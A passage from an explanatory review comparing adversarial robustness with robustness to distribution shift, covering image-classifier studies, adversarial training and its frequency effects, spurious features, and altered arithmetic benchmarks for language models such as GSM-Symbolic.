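| Against ℓ∞ perturbations | 83.4% | 64.6% | −1.1 | 49.4% |
| VR, designed for unseen attacks | 72.9% | 56.4% | +0.5 | 48.9% |

A model can be strong against one failure and nearly defenceless against the other. CARD-Deck handled the dataset shifts best but had almost no adversarial robustness. The ordinary adversarially trained network withstood about half of the attacks but did slightly worse under shift than expected from its accuracy. Corruptions make up half of the dataset-shift average, and the first two methods were designed for them, so their advantage may be smaller on natural shifts alone.

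Robustness to one attack did not always carry over to another either. Robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations correlated with robustness to larger perturbation budgets, other norms and recolouring. On CIFAR-10, it was almost uncorrelated with robustness to geometric distortion and to one of the attacks based on visual similarity. A method called HE ranked 70th against the attack used in its training but third overall, because it withstood unseen attacks unusually well.

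When Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images before the attack, the average model lost 9 points of adversarial robustness, but one model, HAT, lost 46. A test on clean images would not reveal this failure. Ford and colleagues had proposed measuring accuracy on noisy images as a quick check on defences.

Li and colleagues also extended their trend lines to a hypothetical model that no attack could fool on familiar images. On shifted images, that model would withstand only 66% of ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. These limits depend on the lines continuing far beyond the data, since their most robust CIFAR-10 model withstood 70.7% of attacks on familiar images.

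### Language models

The comparisons for language models are much smaller. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with nine other models shortly after its release. The paper tested adversarial robustness on existing sets of sentences that people or programs had altered to cause errors. It tested distribution shift on product reviews from the online shop Flipkart and a set of medical cases called DDXPlus, both published in 2022, after the reported end of ChatGPT's training data.

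ChatGPT had the lowest rate of successful attacks on all six adversarial classification tasks, and it came first on the medical cases and joint first on the Flipkart reviews. The comparison did not adjust for ordinary accuracy, so this pattern could reflect either a single underlying robustness or greater general capability. DeBERTa-L, a much smaller model, tied with ChatGPT on the reviews but had the worst result of the ten models on altered sentences from a sentiment test, where attacks succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with 39.9% for ChatGPT.

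The test sets were also small. One adversarial task had 78 items and another 81, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Two unrelated models, GPT-J and BLOOM, have identical scores in seven of the eight columns. They may have given the same default answer to nearly every item, or someone may have made a copying error. Either way, the table contains fewer than ten useful comparisons.

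In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) examined whether the two kinds of robustness go together. They tested three models from 2023 on two adversarial benchmarks and on Flipkart and DDXPlus. The models were Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Llama 2 with 13 billion, and Mixtral 8x7B. They ran every benchmark with the plain prompt and with two prompting strategies, one that had the model inspect and clean up the input in stages and another that had it rewrite the input to resemble given examples. On Flipkart and DDXPlus, they also tried a version of the first strategy adapted to unusual inputs.

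The line fitted to each model's adversarial scores against its scores under shift was nearly flat for the smaller Llama 2, sloped downwards for the larger one and sloped upwards for Mixtral. Each slope describes whether the prompting strategies that help a model against adversarial inputs also help it under shift, not how models compare with one another. A positive slope could simply mean that one strategy suits the model better.

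These slopes deserve little weight because only three strategies appear on both sides, so each pair of benchmarks contributes about three points. With three independent points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities will show a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, half the time. Combining four pairs of benchmarks gives around a dozen points, but they aren't independent because the same scores recur in several of them.

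Yang and colleagues also rescaled each benchmark so that a model's worst strategy scored 0 and its best scored 1. Mixtral's accuracy varied across strategies by 4.3 points on Flipkart, about the margin of error for 300 reviews, and by 23 points on DDXPlus. Rescaling gave both differences the same influence on the slope.

A single number can therefore change the result. For the smaller Llama 2 on DDXPlus with rewriting, the table lists an accuracy of 0.600 but a recall of 0.160. The two are equal in every other DDXPlus result, so 0.600 may be a misprint for 0.160. Correcting it would move the plain prompt's rescaled score from 0.16 to 0.82. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger Llama 2's negative slope largely to one strategy's poor result on one benchmark, and they call for more benchmarks and larger models before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

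### What correlation can show about cause

Even a strong correlation across models would not prove that the two failures have a common cause. More varied training data might help models handle new places by weakening the link between animals and backgrounds, and help them resist an adversary for an unrelated reason. Models trained on more varied data would then withstand both better, and adjusting for ordinary accuracy would not remove the correlation.

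A weak correlation is also ambiguous. On ImageNetV2, even the models trained on extra data gained only a point or two of effective robustness, while sampling error can reach about one point. Some of that error is common to all models and cancels out, but the rest would hide a modest relation. Nearly all networks without adversarial training fail completely under a strong attack, so their adversarial robustness varies too little to show whether it is related to anything else. Adversarial training could also remove a weakness that both failures share while adding a new one, as it did when it helped with noise and hurt in fog, and the two effects could cancel in an average.

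Many of the 204 models in Taori and colleagues' study shared an architecture, a training set or both, so they amount to fewer than 204 independent tests.

CARD-Deck had the best accuracy under shift but almost no resistance to an adversary, so a single weakness cannot be responsible for nearly all failures of both kinds. The failures may still share some causes, and those causes may matter more for certain shifts, such as paintings or neighbouring video frames. Comparing finished models cannot settle this, because they differ in data, design and training at once. An experiment that changes only the training can isolate the effect of training.

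## Does training against one failure help with the other?

If one weakness caused both failures, a training method that removed it would make a model better on both out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial perturbations, even if the method targeted only one. Researchers can check this by training the same network in two ways, which tests for a shared cause more directly than comparing finished models.

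Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, and accuracy under shift tends to fall with it, so a worse score on new photographs may only reflect the drop in ordinary accuracy. A method that improves both kinds of robustness supports a shared cause, but if it improves one and harms the other, either the causes are separate or a side effect of the method outweighed the shared benefit. To tell which, researchers have to find out what the training changed inside the model.

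### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training takes a small batch of images, computes the loss, and adjusts the model's weights to lower it. Adversarial training adds a search before each adjustment. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, each round runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, use projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for a perturbation within the budget ε that raises the current model's loss.
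3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
5. Take the next batch and search again from scratch.

The goal is to find the weights θ with the lowest adversarial loss:

min over θ of E[max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

The inner search approximates the maximum, and the outer update works toward the minimum. The search must start over after every update because the update changes which perturbations do harm. With ten search steps, one round takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Ford and colleagues compared this procedure with training on random noise, which replaces the search with a random draw.

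### Why it helps with noise but not with fog

Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network better on noise and several kinds of blur but worse on fog and low contrast. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues proposed an explanation based on image frequency in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). Noise is more concentrated in high frequencies (fine detail) than natural images are, and blur also mostly alters high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies (broad gradations of light). A network that learned to ignore high frequencies would therefore withstand noise and blur better but depend more on the low frequencies that fog and reduced contrast disturb.

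To test this, they added single-frequency wave patterns to CIFAR-10 images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and measured the error rate at each frequency. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise training both made the network much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When they used stronger random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

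They also trained a network with a filter in front of it that removed the high frequencies from every image. This network was trained without adversarial perturbations or random noise, so any resemblance to the adversarially trained network had to come from the missing frequencies. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five levels of severity. The last column shows results for AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on clean images.

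| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | High frequencies removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

The filter reproduced the pattern, with gains on noise and blur and losses on fog and contrast. This is good evidence that frequency accounts for much of the trade-off. (Because the table averages over severity levels, it understates the losses in the severest fog and the lowest contrast.)

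Whether adversarial training helps with corruptions overall depends on how one averages the results. It raised mean accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%. But Yin and colleagues also divided the network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and averaged the ratios, and by that measure adversarial training made errors 8% more frequent. The error rate nearly halved on shot noise, from 32.3% to 17.3%, but nearly tripled in fog, from 10.0% to 27.4%. The ratios give more weight to corruptions that the ordinary network already handled well, such as fog.

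A corruption's frequencies do not fully explain which training will help against it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as they had hoped, but its accuracy in the severest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. In another experiment, they trained on all corruptions but one and tested on the one left out. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 56.8% to 85.0%, but accuracy in fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies far more easily than low ones, because natural images carry most of their content in the low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to achieve than robustness to noise.

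The perturbations that PGD found for the ordinary network contained more high frequencies than natural images do, but they were spread across the whole frequency range. Several failed defences, such as JPEG compression, had treated adversarial perturbations as a high-frequency problem. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated in the low frequencies, so the attacks that still succeed after adversarial training act in the same broad range as fog and contrast. Adversarial training may have reduced one weakness that makes networks vulnerable to both noise and adversarial attacks, while leaving or deepening another that makes them vulnerable to fog and the remaining attacks. Yin and colleagues did not test whether the same features are responsible.

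AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including fog, without lowering clean accuracy. The researchers had removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests both. A network can therefore gain robustness to noise without losing robustness to fog, at least when its training images vary in many ways. The comparison covered only corruptions, so it doesn't show how AutoAugment would perform against adversarial perturbations.

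### How an adversary can make spurious features useful

Fog and noise affect both the bird and the background, but changing only the background tests whether the classifier relies on a spurious feature. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argued in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can increase this reliance.

They began with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number Y from a list of features X. The true relation is

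Y = θ_opt · X + W,

where W is random noise with standard deviation σ_w. The best weights, θ_opt, are non-zero only for the core features. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information once those are known. With plenty of data, ordinary training therefore gives the spurious features no weight.

An adversary changes this. Write r for the prediction error, Y − θ · X, and suppose that the adversary may change X by at most ε in the ℓp norm. In a linear model, the most harmful change moves the prediction by ε‖θ‖_q, always in the direction that makes the error larger. Here ‖θ‖_q measures the size of the weights in the norm paired with ℓp, given by 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ2 adversary goes with the ℓ2 size of the weights, an ℓ∞ adversary with the sum of their absolute values, and an ℓ1 adversary with the largest single weight. The loss on one item is then

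(|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².

To average this over all items, one needs the average of r² and the average of |r|. The features and the noise follow bell curves, so r does too. Its variance is

σ_θ² = (θ − θ_opt)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ_opt) + σ_w²,

where Σ records how the features vary together. The average of |r| is c₁σ_θ, with c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Multiplying out the square and averaging gives

σ_θ² + 2c₁εσ_θ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²,

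which, with c₂ = 1 − c₁², is the same as

c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)².

Ordinary training minimises σ_θ² alone. Adversarial training also has to keep ‖θ‖_q small, which it can do by spreading the weight over more features. An ℓ2 adversary can put its whole budget into a single feature with a large weight, but if the same total weight is spread over several features, the adversary has to divide its budget among them and moves the prediction less.

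A made-up case shows the size of the effect. The core reading x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, and Y is x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A spurious reading x₂ equals x₁ plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The adversary has a budget of 0.5. The table gives the average squared error of two rules. The last column gives their error when there is no adversary but x₂ has become unrelated to x₁.

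| Rule | Ordinary data | ℓ2 adversary | ℓ∞ adversary | Correlation broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 on x₁ | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Weight ½ on each reading | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Against an ℓ2 adversary, the shared rule, which uses the spurious reading, does better than the core rule. Shrinking the weight on x₁ would not do as well, because no rule based on x₁ alone brings the loss below 0.32. But when the correlation breaks, the shared rule's error is more than 50 times the core rule's.

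The ℓ∞ column is different because an ℓ∞ budget limits each change separately. An adversary who alters x₁ by 0.5 can also alter x₂ by 0.5, so spreading the weight gains nothing. Spreading can still help if the spurious feature is large. If x₂ is multiplied by 3 and its weight is cut to a third, the predictions stay the same, but the ℓ∞ loss of the shared rule drops from 0.43 to 0.24, below the core rule's 0.34, because a change of 0.5 is now smaller relative to x₂. The background of a photograph may be a feature of this kind, since it covers many pixels and a faint perturbation cannot turn water into grass.

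Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they minimised the loss for a model with two core and three spurious features. With ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversaries, a larger budget moved more weight onto the spurious features. With ℓ∞ adversaries, this happened only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they then randomly disturbed the link between the spurious and core features, a model trained on all the features always suffered more than one restricted to the core features.

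In this derivation, adversarial training removes a model's reliance on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere, only when the adversary can change them with a small perturbation. It may increase the model's reliance on the rest. This undermines a simple version of the view that both failures come from spurious features, which implies that adversarial training would remove the model's reliance on all of them.

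### Twenty adversarially trained networks

Real networks are not linear, so Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. They used two network designs (ResNet18 and ResNet50), two norms (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and five perturbation budgets for each norm. They compared these networks with two ordinarily trained ones.

The first test compared two shifts, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet. ImageNet-C corrupts images but leaves each object in its usual setting. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects at home, in unusual rooms and positions and from unusual viewpoints. All 20 adversarially trained networks had lower accuracy on ordinary photographs than their standard counterparts, so Moayeri and colleagues compared the share of that accuracy each network kept under shift. Every network, standard or adversarially trained, kept about the same share on ImageNet-C, but the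 adversarially trained networks kept less on ObjectNet. They attribute the difference to spurious correlations, which still hold in ImageNet-C but not in ObjectNet.

ObjectNet changes the object's angle as well as its background, so its results do not isolate the effect of the background. One would also expect adversarially trained networks to keep a somewhat smaller share of their accuracy simply because they are less accurate to begin with. On ImageNetV2, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts 68.6% for a standard model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 46.4% for one with 60%. The first keeps 86% of its accuracy and the second 77%, although neither has had adversarial training. A fairer test would compare adversarially trained networks with standard ones of equal accuracy, as effective robustness does. The flat result on ImageNet-C may also hide gains on noise that cancel losses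 in fog.

Two other tests changed the background and kept the object. ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. Two of its versions put the objects on new backgrounds, one using backgrounds from other pictures of the same class and the other using backgrounds from a random class. The gap in accuracy between these versions measures how much a network depends on a matching background. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than the standard networks. A mismatched background removed 18.9% of the accuracy of the ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet50.

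The second test used Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training pictures show a water bird on water or a land bird on land. Each network was frozen except for a new final layer, which was trained to tell the two kinds of bird apart. On mismatched pictures, accuracy fell more for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks than for the corresponding standard network. In both tests the gap almost always grew with the training budget, which makes it likely that the adversarial training was responsible.

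The evidence is therefore strong for ℓ2 training but weak for ℓ∞ training, where about half of the networks changed in each direction. The linear model predicts this kind of difference, because in that model an ℓ∞ adversary encourages reliance on spurious features only when those features are large.

Moayeri and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse by adding a spurious feature and measuring adversarial robustness. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that most pictures from the first five classes were slightly red and most from the other five slightly green. They trained ResNet18 networks with this correlation at various strengths and attacked them on test images with the same tints. Stronger correlations led to higher accuracy under attack. This gain was up to four times the gain on unperturbed images, so the tint did more than make the task easier. The researchers call the example contrived,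 but it shows that a spurious feature can protect a network from an adversary as long as the correlation holds.

### Conditions under which the trade-off disappears

The weaker results for ℓ∞ training suggest that the trade-off has exceptions. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) worked out when these exceptions should occur for a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. The core feature always matches the label. The spurious feature matches the label in a share ζ of the training items and in half of the test items, so a classifier that relies on the spurious feature does worse in testing.

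Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the model and the perturbations keep changing in response to each other. Wang and colleagues therefore split it into two stages. They first find the best classifier for the clean data, then perturb every training item once against it and find the best classifier for the perturbed data. They compare the two classifiers' accuracy on balanced test items.

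Two properties of the data decide the outcome. One is ζ, the strength of the spurious correlation. The other is how easily each feature separates its two values, which depends on the distance between the two clusters of readings relative to their spread. With ℓ∞ perturbations, the second classifier can do better under shift in two situations:

- **Moderate bias.** The spurious feature often matches the label but far from always. The improvement then appears for a wide range of separabilities.
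- **An easy core feature.** The bias is severe, but the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one.

When the bias is severe and the spurious feature is the easier one, adversarial training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations lowers accuracy under distribution shift. Training with ℓ2 perturbations showed no consistent region of improvement.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. An ℓ∞ perturbation moves every feature by the same amount against the label, so it proportionally weakens the feature with the smallest average link to the label the most. Suppose the core and spurious features both average 1 in size, and the spurious one matches the label 60% of the time. Its average link is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A perturbation of 0.1 halves that link but removes only a tenth of the core feature's, so retraining shifts weight towards the core feature. If the spurious feature instead averages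 3 in size and matches the label 95% of the time, its average link is 2.7. The same perturbation removes less than 4% of that link and still a tenth of the core feature's, so retraining shifts weight towards the spurious feature. An ℓ2 adversary applies most of its perturbation to the feature with the larger weight, which is often the core feature, so the core feature loses the advantage it had in the first case.

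This result refines Moayeri and colleagues' finding. In both analyses, the effect of ℓ∞ training depends on how large the spurious signal is relative to the core signal. Wang and colleagues add the strength of the correlation as a factor, and they identify cases where adversarial training helps under shift rather than just doing no harm.

Wang and colleagues tested only synthetic data consisting of two normally distributed readings. The full procedure, which runs a new search at every step, gave much the same pattern as the two-stage version. The calculations use a budget of only 0.01 for readings that average between 0.5 and 3, so they indicate the direction of the effect more than its size. They acknowledge that separability is difficult to measure in real images. Until someone measures it, nobody can use these conditions to predict whether ℓ∞ training will help or harm a particular image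 classifier.

### One perturbation for each source of data

If adversarial training falls short because it perturbs the wrong features, a different kind of perturbation might work better. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried one based on invariant learning, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way wherever the data come from.

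Invariant learning needs training data from several sources, or domains. Suppose 90% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 60% in photographs from another. The best weight for a classifier to give grass differs between the two countries, but the best weight for the animal's shape can be the same. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the best-known method of this kind, looks for features that make the same final classifier best in every domain, which should exclude grass.

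Xin and colleagues noticed a resemblance to adversarial training. For a small ε, adversarial loss is approximately

ordinary loss + ε × (average size of the gradient),

where an image's gradient records how its loss responds to changes in its pixels. The usual practical version of IRM also adds a penalty based on a gradient, but it averages over each domain before measuring the size. They therefore designed domain-wise adversarial training, which applies the same perturbation to every image from a domain. Its loss in each domain is approximately

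ordinary loss + ε × (size of the average gradient).

The domain-wise penalty combines the gradients of a domain's images before measuring their size. If brightening a pixel raises one image's loss and lowers another's by the same amount, the two gradients cancel and the penalty is zero. If it raises both losses, the penalty remains. The method therefore penalises only sensitivities that the images of a domain share, which Xin and colleagues expected to concern the common background more than the individual animals. They proved that the IRM penalty is the square of a reweighted version of the domain-wise penalty. If every domain contains a single image, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

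They tested it on two kinds of shift. In a correlation shift, a spurious feature keeps its usual range of values but its link to the label changes. Their examples were digits whose colour is misleading and NICO, a set of photographs of objects in various settings. In a diversity shift, new values of the spurious feature appear. Their examples were PACS, a set of pictures in four styles, and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from several places. The table gives percentage accuracy on domains left out of training.

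| Training | Coloured digits | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 42.6 |
| IRM | 70.2 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 42.0 |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per image | 57.9 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, one perturbation for all images | 58.7 | 69.1 | 80.7 | 41.9 |
| Adversarial, one perturbation per domain | 68.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 | 42.7 |

Ordinary adversarial training did not help with the correlation shifts, which fits Moayeri and colleagues' results. The domain-wise method gained almost ten points on the coloured digits, half a point on NICO (with a margin of error of about 1.7) and a tenth of a point on Terra Incognita. Xin and colleagues emphasise that it never did worse than ordinary training, but only the gain on the digits is large, and IRM did better on that task.

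They also trained on the version of ImageNet-9 with matching backgrounds and tested on the version with random backgrounds. Accuracy was 71.9% with ordinary training and 72.6% with the domain-wise method, a difference of about 30 pictures out of 4,185. Attention maps for NICO, which mark the parts of a picture that most influence the answer, were centred on the object after domain-wise training and more often on the surroundings after the other kinds of training.

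Training against the most harmful change therefore helps somewhat with shift, provided that the change resembles one between domains. These comparisons measure accuracy on new domains, so they don't show whether the training also protects against adversarial perturbations. A model trained against one shared perturbation per domain has not been trained against an adversary who picks a new perturbation for every image.

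### Remedies for shift, tested under attack

Most of the experiments so far tested how adversarial defences perform under distribution shift. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) instead measured how methods for improving out-of-distribution accuracy affect adversarial robustness in natural language inference, question answering and image classification.

In language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Gokhale and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on a dataset called SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. They compared this with four alternatives:

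- **More sources.** They added a second dataset, drawn from a wider range of American English.
- **Augmentation.** They doubled the data with automatically altered copies of the sentences.
- **Debiasing.** They used a training method that models known biases in the data so that the main model can learn to disregard them.
- **Filtering.** They used weak classifiers to identify the items that were easy to get right, removed 90% of the data in this way, and trained on the rest. Easy items are supposed to be the ones most likely to contain a shortcut.

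They reported the average over ten out-of-distribution tests. Three come from a collection called HANS, which checks whether a model predicts that one sentence implies another whenever the second uses only words from the first. For example, "The judge beside the lawyers laughed" does not imply "The lawyers laughed". The table separates HANS from the other seven tests and gives accuracy in per cent.

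| Training data or method | Ordinary test | Average of three HANS tests | Average of seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6 | 46.1 | 68.4 |
| More sources | 87.8 | 50.8 | 68.7 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 | 50.7 | 68.5 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 51.2 | 68.6 |
| Filtering | 62.6 | 59.6 | 68.4 |

Filtering raised the average over all ten tests from 61.7% to 65.8%, the largest gain of any method. But this gain came entirely from HANS, as did nearly all of the smaller gains from the other methods. Filtering appears to have weakened one shortcut, and it lowered the score on the ordinary test by 27 points. Gokhale and colleagues found that filtering lowered out-of-distribution accuracy in question answering and image classification.

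Two tests measured robustness. The first was an adversarial attack that replaced words until the model changed its answer, and it counted the attempts needed (about 54 for the model trained only on SNLI). The second measured accuracy on test sentences altered by fixed rules, such as swapping letters or substituting synonyms. Because the second test doesn't search for changes that fool the model, it is closer to a set of corruptions.

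More sources, augmentation and debiasing improved both measures. Filtering lowered accuracy under every fixed alteration, and Gokhale and colleagues report that it significantly reduced robustness in all three tasks. Part of the loss in language inference is unsurprising because the altered sentences come from the ordinary SNLI test set, and a model that gets only 62.6% of the unaltered sentences right is unlikely to do well on altered copies.

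Extra data helped with both failures here. This fits the comparison of image classifiers, where only larger and more varied training sets helped across several natural shifts. The two failures may share a cause, or varied data may help with each for a separate reason. The filtering result is harder to explain by a single cause, because weakening a shortcut improved performance on the sentences designed to expose it but did not protect the model from altered words.

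### The remedies compared

The table sets out the effect of each remedy relative to ordinary training. A dash means that these comparisons give no result.

| Remedy | Adversarial robustness | Corruptions | Broken spurious correlations | Other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Much better against the kind of attack used in training | Better on noise and several kinds of blur, worse in fog and low contrast | Usually worse after ℓ2 training, mixed after ℓ∞ training | Little change across picture styles and wildlife sites |
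| Training on random noise | Somewhat better | Better on noise, worse in fog and low contrast | – | – |
| AutoAugment | – | Better on 14 of 15 | – | – |
| Domain-wise adversarial training | – | – | Much better on coloured digits, no clear change on NICO | Little change across picture styles and wildlife sites |
| More sources of training data | Better for language models | – | Better on HANS | Better for several natural shifts in images, little change on other language inference tests |
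| Text augmentation | Better | – | Better on HANS | Little change on other language inference tests |
| Debiasing | Better | – | Better on HANS | Little change on other language inference tests |
| Filtering out easy items | Worse | – | Much better on HANS | No gain on other language inference tests, worse in question answering and image classification |

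## What altered benchmarks show about language models

The comparisons of language models described so far rest on a few small test sets, while altered benchmarks offer far more data. Researchers make them by changing the items of an existing benchmark according to a rule fixed in advance, such as replacing the numbers in arithmetic problems or adding typos to questions, rather than by searching for changes that make a particular model fail. Scores usually fall, by 3 points in some cases and more than 60 in others, and the same drop can have several causes.

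### What could lower the score

Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of word problems but only 80% of the reworded versions. The new wording may be unlike the text in the model's training data, in which case the drop comes from distribution shift. The drop may instead be a sign of adversarial weakness, if nearly every problem has some small change that makes the model answer wrongly and the rewording happened to include such changes. If the training data contained the original problems and their answers, contamination inflated the first score, and 80% is the fairer one. The model may also have refused to answer, reached its output limit, or given the right answer in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. Or the reworded problems may just be harder.

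These causes should leave different patterns in the results.

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Distribution shift | The drop also occurs on newly written items, depends on the kind of change, and shrinks after training on similar changes |
| Adversarial weakness | A change fixed in advance costs little on average, but a search for the worst change to each item costs much more |
| Contamination | The drop occurs on well-known items but not on new ones, and some wrong answers are the right answers to the originals |
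| Scoring | Many failures are refusals, cut-off answers or unreadable ones |
| Added difficulty | People also do worse on the altered items |

Distribution shift is hard to establish for a language model because outsiders usually don't know its training distribution. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, P is the collection that supplied the photographs. A language model learns from a large part of the public web and then from further examples, many written by people or other models for training. Developers rarely publish this data, so outsiders cannot check how often it contains an arithmetic problem with an irrelevant sentence or a question with its words in reverse order. The data also changes from one model to the next, and once a benchmark is online, later models may train on it. Researchers therefore usually have to rely on how they made an item to argue that it is out of distribution.

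Researchers can check for contamination by searching public training data for copies of the test items, though a search for exact copies misses paraphrases and translations. They can also write new items of the same kind and compare the scores, but the new items must be equally hard, which the rebuilt ImageNet test set showed is difficult to achieve. Altering the original items changes the difficulty less. If a model wrongly gives the original answer to an altered problem, it has probably memorised the original.

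### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered problems from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems. They turned 100 of its test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and set conditions on the values, such as that the answer must be a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave them 5,000 problems that need the same reasoning as the originals. They also made versions with one or two more clauses that affect the answer, and a set called GSM-NoOp, where each problem contains a clause that looks relevant but is not. The table gives percentage accuracy for six of the 25 models, all of which are now out of date.

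| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One more relevant clause | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
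| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models, but most of the smaller ones lost between 3 and 12 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed contamination as one explanation. Scores stayed closer to those on the original problems when they changed only the names than when they changed the numbers, which fits this explanation because a memorised answer is still right after a change of name but usually wrong after a change of number. The new problems also had slightly more three-digit answers, which could have made them harder, but this probably matters little because the two models whose arithmetic the researchers checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

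But the drops may be partly chance. The researchers' significance test treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, although a score of 87% on that many problems has a margin of error of about 7 points. They concede in an appendix that the drops are not significant under a test, recommended by other researchers, that allows for this uncertainty. Most of the 25 models scored higher on the originals, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They all answered the same 100 problems, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the average new version, every model would have benefited. Comparing each original with its own 50 versions would be a more sensitive test.

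Mirzadeh and colleagues also divided the new problems into 50 sets of 100, with one version of each template per set, and were struck by how much the scores varied. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. This shows that the model solves some versions of a problem and fails on others, but the gap is no larger than chance would produce. A model with a 79% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, would have a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst sets.

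### Memorised answers and familiar content

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in arithmetic problems automatically and tested more recent models. A language model converts each problem into a formula, and a program checks that the formula gives the known answer. The language model then proposes new numbers and edits the text, and the program recalculates the answer. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72. The new version has 30 friends and a fifth as many clips, for a total of 36.

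The study began with 2,000 GSM8K problems and kept the 1,885 that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had answered correctly. After strict checks, 732 altered problems remained.

| Model | Accuracy on the 2,000 originals | Accuracy on the 732 altered problems | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |

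The reported drops are measured from 100% for every model, although only GPT-OSS had solved all the source problems. Based on the totals, DeepSeek-R1 must have solved between 82% and 88% of the 1,885, and Gemma 4 between 80% and 86%. If the 732 problems are typical of the rest, the real drops are about 1 to 7 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 6 to 12 points for Gemma 4.

Some of GPT-OSS's own 12-point drop may be chance, because a model whose answers vary from run to run would not solve all 1,885 problems a second time. It should still solve at least 94% of them, so chance explains at most about half of the drop. Barker and colleagues add that some apparent failures may be answers that were cut short or that their program could not read.

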